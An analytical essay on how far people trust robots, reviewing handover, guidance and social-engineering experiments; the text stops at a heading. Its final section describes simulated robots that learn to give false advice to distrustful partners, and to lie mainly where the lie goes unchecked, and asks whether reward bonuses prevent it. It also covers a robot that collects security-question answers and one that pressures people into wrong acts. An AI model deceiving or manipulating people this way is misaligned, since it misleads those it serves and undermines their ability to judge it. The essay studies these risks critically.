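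Obedience is weak evidence of trust here. A guest may pour juice into a plant because refusing seems rude, or because it is someone else's plant and the experimenters presumably know what they are doing. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a small Carnegie Mellon University project by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, gives some support to the second explanation. A robot told students where to put kitchen items, sometimes wrongly. Participants who met the faultier versions hesitated more and often looked to the experimenters for confirmation before a risky step, such as throwing a full bottle of dish soap in the bin.

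The project found no significant difference in trust between its groups, but its averages and p-values are consistent with groups of only three people, so this is very weak evidence that the groups trusted the robot equally. The glances are more informative, because people who check with the experimenter before obeying the robot are relying at least partly on the experimenter, which a patient alone with a care robot can't do.

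### A robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues put a small wheeled robot at the card-locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator steered the robot, which asked passers-by to let it in. People learned only afterwards that they had been in a study. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting others in, and less than a week earlier an email had warned students about thieves who got in that way.

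In some trials the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others it carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery. 108 people took part in 72 trials, alone or in groups of two to five.

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let the plain robot out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Let the plain robot in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
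| Let the cookie robot in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Most people who were alone when they met the plain robot did not let it in, so people don't seem to trust every robot that asks. They were much more likely to let in the robot carrying cookies. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it wanted, while almost everyone who met the one with cookies thought it was making a delivery. Giving a robot an apparent purpose therefore seems to be an easy way to get people to comply, and the sign on the guide robot may have had the same effect.

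Booth and colleagues count every case of someone letting the robot in as overtrust. That makes sense for a security guard, who cares only whether the robot got in, but it is weak evidence of what people believed. One participant said she helped only to share the video on Snapchat. In one group that let the robot in, someone kicked it. The team itself suggests that people may have complied because the situation was novel or because shutting a door on a robot felt rude.

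People may also be just as willing to let in human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The experiment didn't test a human stranger at the same dormitory doors, so it can't separate trust in robots from ordinary carelessness about letting strangers in.

The strangest result is that people helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which someone mentioned that it might be a bomb. They helped in 29 of the other 57 trials (51%). The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. Booth and colleagues report asking people who helped about their "concerns or hesitations", but asking those who refused why they had refused. The first question could have led helpers to list fears they had barely considered at the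 time. Even so, the 13 cases are hard to explain as trust in the robot. The team suggests that people assumed someone else would deal with the danger.

### When one mistake halves trust

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) suggests that a robot's mistakes do matter to people, though the smoke experiment, by some of the same researchers, might suggest otherwise. Its two experiments had 106 and 129 participants, recruited online. Each person had to find the exit of a virtual office building twice, and chose before each round whether to have a robot as a guide. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, one that took a roundabout route needed 90, and a third went to a corner with no exit and stopped.

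When the robot performed badly, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53%. Participants' answers also matched their choices about using the robot fairly well, with a correlation of 0.745. If half of the participants had reported trust and half had used the robot, that correlation would mean that answer and choice agreed for about 87% of them.

The team submitted this work a year before it presented the smoke experiment, which helps explain why it expected people to stop following the robot. The two settings differ in ways that could matter. Online participants chose calmly between rounds, after the robot had failed at the same task they were about to give it. In the smoke, people had to act at once, and the robot had failed only at finding a meeting room. Real smoke may also push people to follow whatever guidance is available. This is roughly the institute's explanation, that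 the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

In the pilot tests for the virtual building, one robot kept searching everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes before they realised it had failed. When another robot kept running into a wall, people did not understand that it had failed at all. This matters for handovers because people can lower their trust only after failures they recognise. A customer who drops a cup because the gripper opened too early may well blame her own clumsiness and reach out the same way next time.

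Trust can also fall too far. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022) notes that people often expect an automated system to be perfect, then trust it too little once it errs. In the paper's online experiment, people did sums or judged facial expressions with a partner presented as an AI agent, a human or a social robot. The partner answered the first 12 problems correctly, the next 12 wrongly and the last 12 correctly. Among the 156 people analysed, trust in the AI agent fell more sharply after the first errors than trust in the human did.

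Ratings of the robot fell between those of the AI agent and the human, and the team suggests that humanlike features could help prevent both extremes. The evidence for this is weak, because the only significant differences were between the AI agent and the human, and participants saw just a picture of the robot.

### Eight handovers after a failure

In the handover study, 68 newcomers each took an object eight times from a gripper that opened at a pull of 3 newtons. Because people repeated the handover, the study comes closer to showing what they do with their hands after a robot fails. Experiments that use a virtual building or a picture cannot show this.

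Khanna and colleagues had people work with a robot to fill a shelf, and programmed the robot to fail at picking up, carrying or placing certain objects. After each failure, the robot explained what had gone wrong and asked for help. In eight cases, the person helped by taking the object back. The researchers classified each person's pull as quick, slow or too weak to open the gripper before it opened by itself. They also recorded whether people used one hand or two, and interpreted two hands as extra caution.

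| Largest change over the session | People |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Only between one hand and two | 4 |
| Between a quick pull and a slow pull | 17 |
| Between pulling and holding without enough pull | 27 |

Of the 68 people, 44 (65%) changed how they pulled. A robot that based its release rule on a person's first handover would often have the wrong rule later in the same session.

The study can't show whether the changes reflect rising or falling trust. The counts combine changes in both directions. The release rule also rewarded two opposite habits, since both pulling and waiting worked for the people who tried them. Every one of these handovers followed a failure, so there is no comparison with handovers that followed a success. The amount of explanation also varied from round to round.

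Even a single handover is hard to interpret, because a person who holds the object without pulling may trust the robot too little or too much. Khanna and colleagues describe this behavior as extremely cautious, but some of the people who did it also told the robot to let go. They were overestimating the robot, which could not respond to speech in that situation.

Eight handovers in one session also give people little experience with a robot. Rhim and colleagues point out that most trust experiments involve a single encounter, so they cannot show trust growing or declining over time. They predict that people will judge a new robot mainly by whether it does what they expect, and will later draw on what they have learned about it. A patient who has taken 500 cups from the same robot arm may behave differently from all 68 newcomers. She may have learned exactly when the arm lets go, or she may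 have stopped watching it.

### Too little trust also spills coffee

Research on overtrust gets more attention than research on undertrust, partly because its findings make more interesting stories. But Rhim and colleagues note that many reports show the public is reluctant to trust robots, while many studies treat that trust as already established.

A person who is wary of a robot can cause the accident she fears. Suppose she snatches a 0.5 kg mug of coffee from the gripper to get her hand away quickly, and is pulling with 15 N by the time the fingers open. If her forearm has an effective mass of 2 kg, the arm and mug accelerate together at 6 m/s². In the roughly 150 milliseconds before she can react, the mug moves nearly 7 cm and reaches 0.9 m/s, which will probably spill much of the coffee on her.

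If she flinches instead, her brief touch may be enough to make a robot with a sensitive release rule drop the mug.

Some people avoid the robot altogether. At the dormitory, one student heard the robot's request, backed away slowly and went in through another door about 20 metres away. Another ran to fetch the security guard. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues write that workers with little trust in a robot may refuse to give it tasks or may switch it off. In a home, a patient who won't take a glass of water from an assistive arm may get out of bed to fetch it and fall.

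Avoiding a robot is a mistake only if the robot is more trustworthy than the person thinks. The student who used the other door was following the signs. A person is right to refuse a hot drink from a robot that fails in a third of its handovers, and persuading her to trust it would make her less safe.

### Asking people and watching their hands

These experiments measured trust in different ways, which may explain much of the disagreement between their results. Reported trust correlated strongly with behaviour in the virtual building (0.745), but less so in the dormitory (0.38). Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared about 56% of their variation in the virtual building and 15% in the dormitory.

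Differences between the questions explain at least some of the gap. Robinette, Howard and Wagner asked people whether they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to follow it. Booth and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in autonomous systems in general. Answers to a specific question should better predict a specific choice. But both teams asked after people had acted, so some participants may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done.

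Robinette, Howard and Wagner suggest that people who rely on a robot without reporting trust may have another motive, such as curiosity, and that people who report trust without relying on the robot may be giving the answer they think the experimenter wants. Salem and colleagues' participants came close to the first pattern. Those with the faulty robot rated it lower than others rated the working robot, but obeyed it about as often.

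Handover experiments have mostly measured trust with questionnaires, although the blindfold experiment showed that people's ratings don't always match how reliable the robot is. Intent-Handover raised people's trust ratings, but we can't tell from the ratings whether people also reached closer to the gripper.

To detect overtrust in a handover, experimenters would have to compare how often the robot fails with how carefully people watch it and use their hands near it.

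## Can a robot's manner change what people believe and do?

A robot that pauses before letting go of an object can shift people's gaze from its hand to its head. Some people will then do what the robot suggests with its head, even when the suggestion looks wrong.

### One second longer

In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) tested such a pause with HERB, a two-armed research robot with a camera for a head. HERB handed coloured blocks to 32 people, who sorted each one into a yellow or blue box. The experimenters told participants that HERB would move its head and might make suggestions, but that the choice was theirs.

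HERB handed each person five blocks. Three were a single colour, one was half yellow and half blue, and the last was 70% one colour and 30% the other. Once the sensor in HERB's hand detected the person's grip, HERB turned its head towards one of the boxes, looked at it for two seconds and turned back. HERB held the 70/30 block with the main colour on top but looked at the box for the other colour, so anyone who followed its suggestion had to ignore the obvious choice of sorting by the main colour.

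The experiment varied two things, with eight people in each of the four combinations. When HERB handed over a mixed block, it either let go as its head began to turn or held on for about one second longer, until its head had finished turning toward the box. Before the suggestion, it either made eye contact or moved its head just as much without looking at the person's face.

The delay made a large difference with the 70/30 block:

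| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Noticed that HERB was making suggestions | 6 of 16 (38%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Followed it, among those who noticed | 2 of 6 (33%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Average time spent looking at HERB's head | 24.7 s | 50.6 s |

Eye contact did not significantly affect whether people followed the suggestion. They followed it 44% of the time with eye contact and 38% without. HERB's "eyes" are two camera lenses on a flat platform, so eye contact from a robot with a more recognisable face might have a different effect.

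For the evenly coloured block, the effect of the delay was borderline, and the published figures are inconsistent. The overall compliance rate is given as 59%, but the rates of 75% with the delay and 56% without it average 66%. The 56% may be the share who did not comply, since a compliance rate of 44% without the delay would match the total and come closer to the reported test result.

The simplest explanation for the main result is that the delay made people look up and notice the suggestion. Admoni and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because the delay also raised compliance among people who had noticed. They suggest that people may have thought the pause was deliberate and so taken the suggestion more seriously. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Only 18 people noticed the suggestion, and 10 of 12 complied when there was a delay, compared with 2 of 6 when there was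 none. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for this difference. It gives about 0.03 for the difference among all 32 people, so the evidence is stronger for the overall effect than for the proposed explanation.

A few people, however, responded to the pause by concentrating harder on pulling the block out of HERB's hand, which could cause a spill if the object were a full mug.

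Longer pauses may not work as well. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* (Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025), people at Lund University played tic-tac-toe with a humanoid robot that moved immediately, after 4 seconds or after 10. They looked at its face and hands more during a delay, much as people had with HERB. Over the whole game, though, they looked at its hand most often when there was no delay, and the researchers conclude that delays of either length reduced engagement. The robot made no suggestions, so the experiment provides little evidence about compliance, but it does suggest that a robot that pauses often will lose some of the attention it gains from each pause.

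### When does influence become manipulation?

A robot can change what someone does in several ways, and only some of them are objectionable. Suppose a café robot is handing a customer a hot mug:

| What the robot does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| Says that the mug is hot | Informing |
| Holds on briefly and looks at the handle, so that she looks too | Directing attention |
| Says that the mug is cool, to speed up the queue | Deceiving |
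| Looks hurt until she gives up asking for a lid | Manipulating without saying anything false |

Trust manipulation means changing how much a person trusts or relies on a robot by misleading or bypassing their judgement of it. Deception misleads judgement, while guilt, flattery and pressure can bypass it even if everything the robot says is true.

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher says a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a remark, gesture or facial expression, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it. The violation must also serve an ulterior end, either the robot's own or that of someone behind it. This definition doesn't require a false statement, so a robot can deceive someone by distracting her with a true but irrelevant remark.

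Danaher distinguishes three forms of deception by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a robot says a hot mug is cool. Superficial state deception suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks. Hidden state deception conceals an ability the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording her.

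He considers the hidden kind the most serious and calls it betrayal. More controversially, he argues that the superficial kind is usually not deception. People have to infer one another's feelings from behaviour, and he thinks they should judge a robot the same way. A robot's sad face would then mislead only if it conflicted with the rest of its behaviour. Sherry Turkle, whom he is answering, holds that simulated feeling is never feeling.

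In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on the person who forms the false belief. They argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it to, and that the deception is wrong if it leads to harm. This standard seems more useful for handovers, because a customer who overestimates what a gripper can do can be injured whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

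Ordinary people also seem to distinguish between kinds of deception. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports on a survey of 498 people that used the same three categories, with robots in medical, cleaning and retail work. Respondents accepted some lies more than others.

HERB's pause is a mild case. A person who holds on to an object while handing it over usually isn't sure the other person has it. HERB held on for another reason after its sensor had registered the grasp, so the pause arguably meets Danaher's definition. But the experimenters had told people to expect suggestions, and half of the delay group later said they had based their choice for the 70/30 block on HERB's suggestion. They did so knowingly and were free to ignore it.

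The same pause could serve different purposes. A care robot might hold on to a glass of water while looking at the pills a patient has forgotten, or while looking at a screen that advertises a paid upgrade. Danaher advises asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, but the patient can't tell this by watching the robot's head.

### An apology from a kitchen assistant

People may forgive a clumsy robot if it behaves as though it cares. Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, tested this at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with a humanoid that handed people polystyrene eggs for an imaginary omelette. The 21 people whose data the team analysed came from a group aged 22 to 72. Each worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order, as if interviewing candidates for a job:

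- BERT A said nothing and dropped nothing.
- BERT B said nothing and dropped one of the four eggs, then tried again with its palm facing up.
- BERT C dropped an egg as well, but it could talk. It asked whether the person was ready for each egg. After the drop it looked sad, said sorry and warned that it would try something different.

| | BERT A | BERT B | BERT C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would give it the job | 6 | 0 | 15 |
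| Average trust (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Average frustration (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.80 | 2.23 |

BERT C took about two minutes (50%) longer than the others and had trouble understanding speech in at least nine sessions. One man had to say "yes" four times before BERT C released the egg, but he still preferred that robot. People trusted BERT C about as much as BERT A, even though BERT C, unlike BERT A, had dropped an egg in front of them.

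That trust looks unearned, but some of it was reasonable. People didn't know when to hold out their hands with the silent versions, whereas BERT C told them, and waited if they said no. These changes improve a handover by informing the person.

The sad face is harder to defend. The drop and the apology were both programmed, so the robot probably had not detected a mistake. Someone who concluded that it would notice the next dropped egg may have been wrong, which matters more in practice than whether the robot felt regret.

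The experiment can't show how much the face contributed, because BERT C also spoke, gave warnings and apologised. No version of the robot talked and dropped nothing, so some of the 15 votes may have been cast just because the robot talked.

At the end, BERT C asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job, and people could answer only yes or no. At least nine seemed unsure how to respond. One woman said yes and then chose BERT A on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad and underlined "blackmail". One man felt worse about saying no because the robot's face looked so sad, but the robot was not programmed to react to his answer. He had imagined the sadness, which is the kind of unintended false belief that Sharkey and Sharkey have in mind.

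The question comes close to manipulation because it pressured people without giving them any reason to think better of the robot. It changed what the woman said but not whom she chose. A company whose robots ask customers "Did I hand you that well?" could therefore collect praise even if the gripper lets go too early. Hamacher and colleagues worry similarly about robots that check whether elderly people have taken their medicine, because people may lie to spare the robot's feelings.

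### What an apology repairs

Trust repair means restoring trust after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tracked the trust of 30 students at Virginia Tech as a four-legged robot with an arm helped them with two tasks. It fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and went to count the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task, the robot succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed by design, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-question trust scale after each step.

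| Average trust (0–100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, the failure lowered trust by 19.5 points and the apology restored 8.6 of them, or 44%. This returned trust to almost exactly its level before people had seen the robot do anything (65.3). In the counting task, the apology restored 38% of the lost trust.

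The apology mainly restored people's sense that the robot was friendly. In the fetching task, warmth scores returned to the high 70s, while competence scores, which had fallen from the 70s to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s. That difference makes sense, because an apology is evidence of good manners but not much evidence that the robot can carry a brick. The partial recovery in competence scores still needs explaining, since the robot had done nothing new.

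The apology may not explain all of the recovery in trust. Every participant received one, so there was no comparison group to show how much trust would have recovered without it. In the fetching task, trust fell further after the apology among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, though five people are too few to support a conclusion.

How much should an apology change someone's mind? By Bayes' rule, the odds that the robot is reliable should change as follows:

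new odds = old odds × *P*(apology | reliable) / *P*(apology | unreliable)

If the maker has programmed the robot to apologise after every failure, good and bad robots both apologise with probability 1, so the apology doesn't change the odds that the robot is good. The apology is informative only if a good robot is more likely to give it than a bad one. For example, a robot that apologises only when its own sensors have registered a drop has at least shown that it can detect drops.

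An apology can restore trust in a robot whether or not the robot deserves it. Suppose two café robots each drop a customer's cup, look sad and say sorry. The first robot drops one cup in 1,000. Its customer has seen a rare accident and might otherwise avoid a reliable robot, so the apology brings her trust closer to what the robot deserves. The second robot drops one cup in four. Its customer had just started to learn that it is unreliable, and the apology restores some of his misplaced trust. If the company knows the failure rate and uses the apology to keep him reaching for hot cups, it is manipulating him.

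Naderi and colleagues cite earlier research in which denials, promises and explanations, like apologies, were often effective at repairing trust. Some of these are easier for a person to check than others. If a robot says "I'll hold the next cup until you have both hands on it", the customer can check that promise at the next handover. The promise is false if nobody has changed the robot's release rule. A denial is worse, because a robot that blames the customer for its own early release teaches her to correct the wrong thing.

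### Lowering trust on purpose

Trust dampening means lowering trust before it exceeds what the robot can do, usually by telling people about its limits. The café robot that drops one cup in four could tell customers this and ask them to use both hands. The warning also influences customers, and it may lose the café some business, but it works by giving them better evidence.

Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, tried to build, dampen, break and repair trust in a single session. Participants played a guessing game with a humanoid 32 centimetres tall, which a hidden operator controlled. The robot mimed or described words, and a wrong guess could cost the player a chocolate. The session had five stages:

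1. The robot explained the rules and showed that it could play.
2. It referred to things in the room, to create a sense of shared surroundings.
3. It described its limits and how it processed information, and warned that it might make mistakes.
4. It turned mean and played against its partner.
5. It admitted its faults, showed remorse and then behaved well.

The analysis includes 14 of the 24 participants, because technical problems spoiled the other sessions. Trust fell significantly between the first stage and the fourth, and rose significantly after the repair. The fall was mainly in moral trust, the belief that the robot means well. Trust in the robot's performance did not change significantly.

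This supports the claim that a robot can lower trust and then raise it again within one session. It is weaker evidence for dampening, because Jelínek and Fischer report no separate test of the third stage. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so growing familiarity with the robot may have affected the results. The repair combined an apology with good behaviour, which the researchers included to avoid "cheap talk". This made the repair fairer, since people had more than words to go on, but it also means that the rise in trust can't be credited to the apology alone.

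A robot handing someone an object is more likely to drop it than to become hostile, so designers most need to know whether an honest warning lowers trust by the right amount. People reach carelessly if the warning is too mild and may avoid a robot that works if it is too strong.

### A treasure hunt with a hidden purpose

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away information or doing something against their interests. Con artists do it by winning trust first. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child, follow the same steps. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the details.

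Sixty-one Italians with an average age of 31 came to a laboratory one at a time for a treasure hunt. The robot started with small talk, which they didn't expect. Between jokes, it asked for their birth date, their boss's name, their pet's name, their Facebook username and other details that banks and websites use to reset passwords. Fifty-six people (92%) answered every question, three declined a few, and two ignored the robot and started searching.

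The robot also asked them to come closer, and they moved from an average of 1.48 metres away to 0.57 metres. Most later walked to another table to write down their username, and those who did came back to about the same spot without being asked. The robot's request brought people within arm's reach, so it affected their physical safety as well as their privacy.

In the hunt, people had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50. The robot offered hints, which were always correct. For each egg, between 93% and 100% of people looked where it pointed. They also came to depend on it more. When people failed to find the first egg where the robot pointed, many searched on their own, but by the fifth egg, everyone who failed went straight back for another hint.

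Thirty-seven people found all five eggs. The robot then offered them a bet that the experimenters had not mentioned. If they found one more egg, they would double their money, and if they failed, they would lose it all. The robot added that it thought they should try. All 37 accepted, including people who had scored as highly risk-averse, and some touched the robot's chest to accept before it had finished speaking. Only 16 found the egg. At that success rate, the bet as the robot described it was worth about €6.49 on average, a little less than the €7.50 they already had.

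The experiment can't show that the robot persuaded the 37 people who took the bad bet, because nobody received the same offer from a screen or a person. They may have gambled because the stake was small, they were enjoying the game, and they had no way of knowing the odds. Afterwards, 23 of the 37 (62%) said that the robot had influenced their decision, and nine said that it had not.

The stages should also be judged differently. The hints simply gave people information, and people were right to follow them. With the bet, the robot was open about what it wanted people to do, but the terms it gave were false because the experimenters paid everyone €15 whatever happened. Good hints about eggs are also no evidence of good advice about money, so anyone who accepted the bet because the hints had been reliable trusted the robot too much. The small talk was deceptive by Danaher's definition, because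 people don't expect a friendly chat to be used to collect answers to security questions.

Because they were talking to a machine, many participants didn't suspect a hidden purpose. Five said they felt more open with the robot because it couldn't have ulterior motives, and Aroyo quotes another comment that it behaved ethically "because someone ethical programmed it". The participants were safe here, since they had signed a consent form and nobody really lost any money. But this belief is dangerous in general, because a robot without motives can still serve those of another person.

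The 21 people who lost the bet liked the robot significantly more afterwards, and their trust in its ability also rose. The 16 winners showed no significant change on either measure, though a real change would have been harder to detect in such a small group. Aroyo suggests that people felt for the robot as they would for a child who had lost a game. If so, a likeable robot may keep people's trust even after its advice turns out badly.

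A robot can also pressure people into complying without relying on their trust. In another of Aroyo's experiments, an android built to look like a famous professor made 14 requests of increasing moral difficulty to people in Japan. If someone refused, it repeated the request with a reason, and then begged. Most of the 16 people in the analysis recognised that the requests were wrong but eventually gave in to the robot's authority and obeyed.

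### The case for benign influence

A robot always influences the person it hands a cup to, whether or not its designer intended it. A slow approach calms people, while a fast one alarms them. In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) argue that trust in robots comes from people's natural tendency to treat them as humanlike. They conclude that researchers should ask how far and for what purpose people should trust a robot, as well as how to win that trust.

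Some influence clearly helps. Admoni and colleagues wanted HERB to communicate where speech works badly, as in a noisy room or with someone who is hard of hearing. A pause that makes a cook look at the hot side of a pan before taking it could prevent a burn. A friendly manner may keep a nervous patient from snatching a cup, or from refusing a reliable robot's help and getting out of bed herself. In each case, the robot brings the person's behaviour closer to what she would choose if she knew the facts.

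Some people would go further and allow a robot to deceive for a good purpose. Danaher describes researchers who think robots will need some ability to deceive, because people rely on tact and white lies to get along. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* considers deceiving patients with dementia to help keep them alive. A patient might refuse water from a robot but drink it if the robot said her daughter had sent it. If the alternative is dehydration, the lie is hard to condemn.

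Technology and Society also raises the harder question of whether a good purpose justifies building a robot that can deceive at all. A nurse who tells that lie decides case by case and answers for it, but a robot that can tell it has that ability in every home it enters, and whoever sets its goals, or a planner that learns to pursue them, decides when to use it. Most handovers don't require deception. If the mug is hot or the gripper is unreliable, the robot can say so, and a person who then reaches more carefully has used her own judgement.

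## Can a robot learn to manipulate trust?

Engineers chose HERB's pause and wrote BERT C's apology, but a robot that learns by trial and error could arrive at similar behaviour without anyone choosing it. Suppose a café robot earns a point whenever a customer takes a cup within three seconds. During training it tries different remarks, and customers reach sooner after "it's not hot" than after "careful, it's hot". The learning software makes the robot more likely to repeat remarks that earn points, so it ends up saying "it's not hot" even when the cup is hot.

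A robot can learn to manipulate trust when its behaviour affects what a person believes, its reward depends on what she then does, and the reward doesn't penalise misleading her.

### Trust as a hidden state

Researchers often study this problem with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP describes a situation as a state. At each step, the robot acts, the state changes, and the robot receives a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the robot cannot see the whole state. A robot can see a wine glass on the table, but it has to infer a person's trust from what she does.

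Suppose the robot initially puts the probability that a person trusts it at 50%. A trusting person would let it carry the glass 80% of the time, and a wary person 30% of the time. If the person lets it carry the glass, that probability rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 73%.

The robot then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. Its actions change her trust, which in turn affects what she does. The robot can therefore earn reward by raising or lowering her trust, even if trust is not part of the reward.

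### Advice to a distrustful partner

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) show in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* how this can lead a robot to give false advice. They simulate a reconnaissance mission with no physical contact and no human participants. A robot and a simulated partner search 15 sites in a town. The robot scans each site first and advises the partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. The search then reveals whether there was a threat, and so whether the advice was right.

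The robot's reward is the negative of a cost that combines injury and lost time. With the weights that Guo and colleagues used, the costs are:

| | Partner wears gear | Partner goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust is a number *t* between 0 and 1, and the partner follows the advice with probability *t*:

*t* = *α*/(*α* + *β*)

Right advice adds 10 to *α*, and wrong advice adds 20 to *β*, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do.

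Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what a partner does when not following the robot's advice. In the reverse psychology model, the partner does the opposite of what the robot recommends. In the disuse model, the partner ignores the robot and decides based on an intelligence report received before the mission.

Suppose the robot is certain that there is a threat, trust is 0.3, and the report puts the danger at 50%. The expected costs at this site are:

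| If not following, the partner | Honest advice (wear gear) | False advice (no gear needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 95.3 | 75.7 |
| Decides from the report | 78.2 | 92.9 |

A partner who does the opposite of what the robot advises puts on the gear only 30% of the time after honest advice, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 61 + 0.7 × 110 = 95.3. False advice raises that share to 70% and lowers the expected loss by 19.6. A partner who decides from the report puts on the gear 65% of the time after honest advice but only 35% after false advice, so lying raises the expected loss by 14.7.

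When there is a threat, lying to a partner who does the opposite of what the robot advises saves 49(1 − 2*t*), where *t* is the partner's trust, so lying helps whenever trust is below 0.5. If the partner ignores the robot instead, honest advice is better by 49*t*, so lying never helps.

The false advice in this example makes the partner safer on average, which makes it harder to argue against. But a partner who follows it walks into danger without gear. In a comparable handover, a robot would tell a contrary patient to take a full cup with one hand because it expects her to use two.

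Lying can also make later manipulation easier. If *α* and *β* are both 50, right advice raises trust to 0.55, while wrong advice lowers it to 0.42. Because 0.42 is further from 0.5, the partner's response is easier to predict and exploit after wrong advice. Guo and colleagues found that when the partner's trust was near neutral, a robot would therefore sometimes give wrong advice to become less trusted.

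The result depends entirely on people doing the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes do this with one another, but they provide no evidence that people do it with robots. Wrongly assuming that they do can also raise the mission cost. In simulations with an accurate robot, low initial trust, and a partner who ignored distrusted advice, the average mission cost was 711 when the robot correctly expected to be ignored and 809 when it expected the partner to do the opposite of what it recommended.

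### The trust-seeking reward

To remove the false advice, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for actions that gain trust. In their simulation, the robot earned it whenever its advice turned out to be right. The bonus at site *k* was

*λ*(*k*) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5*k*))

The bonus is worth 30.2 at the first site, 14.6 at the third and 0.04 at the last. In the example above, lying saved 19.6, so the bonus alone makes honest advice better than lying at the first site but not at the third. The robot also plans ahead, which favours honesty for longer because trust is useful at later sites. With several sites left, it gave honest advice in most states, but at the last site it still misled a distrustful partner.

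The next table gives the averages for an accurate robot and a partner who does the opposite when not following. Each average comes from 10,000 simulated missions.

| | Mission cost | Final trust |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust 0.67, no bonus | 798 | 0.60 |
| Initial trust 0.67, with bonus | 801 | 0.63 |
| Initial trust 0.33, no bonus | 768 | 0.22 |
| Initial trust 0.33, with bonus | 833 | 0.35 |

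The bonus adds almost nothing to the mission cost when trust starts high. When trust starts low, it raises the mission cost by about 8% and doesn't seem to remove all the false advice. From the same low start, trust ended at 0.35 for the robot with the bonus and at 0.48 for a robot that assumed the disuse model and so had no reason to lie. Trust in these simulations depends only on how often the advice is right, so the robot with the bonus was wrong more often.

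Some bonuses cannot remove manipulation. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites a proof that certain bonuses leave the robot's best strategy unchanged if the interaction has no fixed end. The standard form is *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ(*s*) is a value assigned to the current state, Φ(*s*′) is the value of the next state, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. If Φ is the level of trust, the robot is rewarded when trust rises and penalized when it falls, but the discounted total of these bonuses is the same whatever the robot does. The bonus can speed up learning, but lying remains the best strategy if it was the best one without the bonus.

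### Lying where nobody checks

Guo and colleagues calculated the best strategy directly. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) had a robot learn a strategy from recorded games. They found that a reward for trust can teach the robot to lie when it won't get caught.

They simulated a version of the card game Cheat. An opponent puts cards face down and says what they are, and the robot's human partner decides whether to challenge the claim. A challenge turns the cards over. The robot secretly knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises the partner. As in Guo's model, the simulated partner tends to go against the advice when trust is low.

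The learning software used 8,000 games in which the robot had given random advice. Yu and colleagues trained it with three different rewards and counted how often the robot used reverse psychology successfully in tests:

| Reward | Opponent cheating | Opponent honest |
|---|---|---|
| Team's result only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team's result plus trust | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team's result, plus trust when trust is low | 192 | 1,468 |

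If the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against a challenge. The distrustful partner challenges anyway and sees from the cards that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest, the robot recommends a challenge and the partner declines. The cards stay face down, so the partner never learns that this advice was also wrong.

The last reward cut exposed lies by 94% but more than tripled hidden ones. Yu and colleagues describe this as a good balance between trust and team performance. It looks less good as a safeguard for the partner, because the robot now lies mostly where she has no chance to correct her trust. The figures are counts rather than rates, so part of the change could come from how often each robot met a distrustful partner.

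### Dropping bottles on purpose

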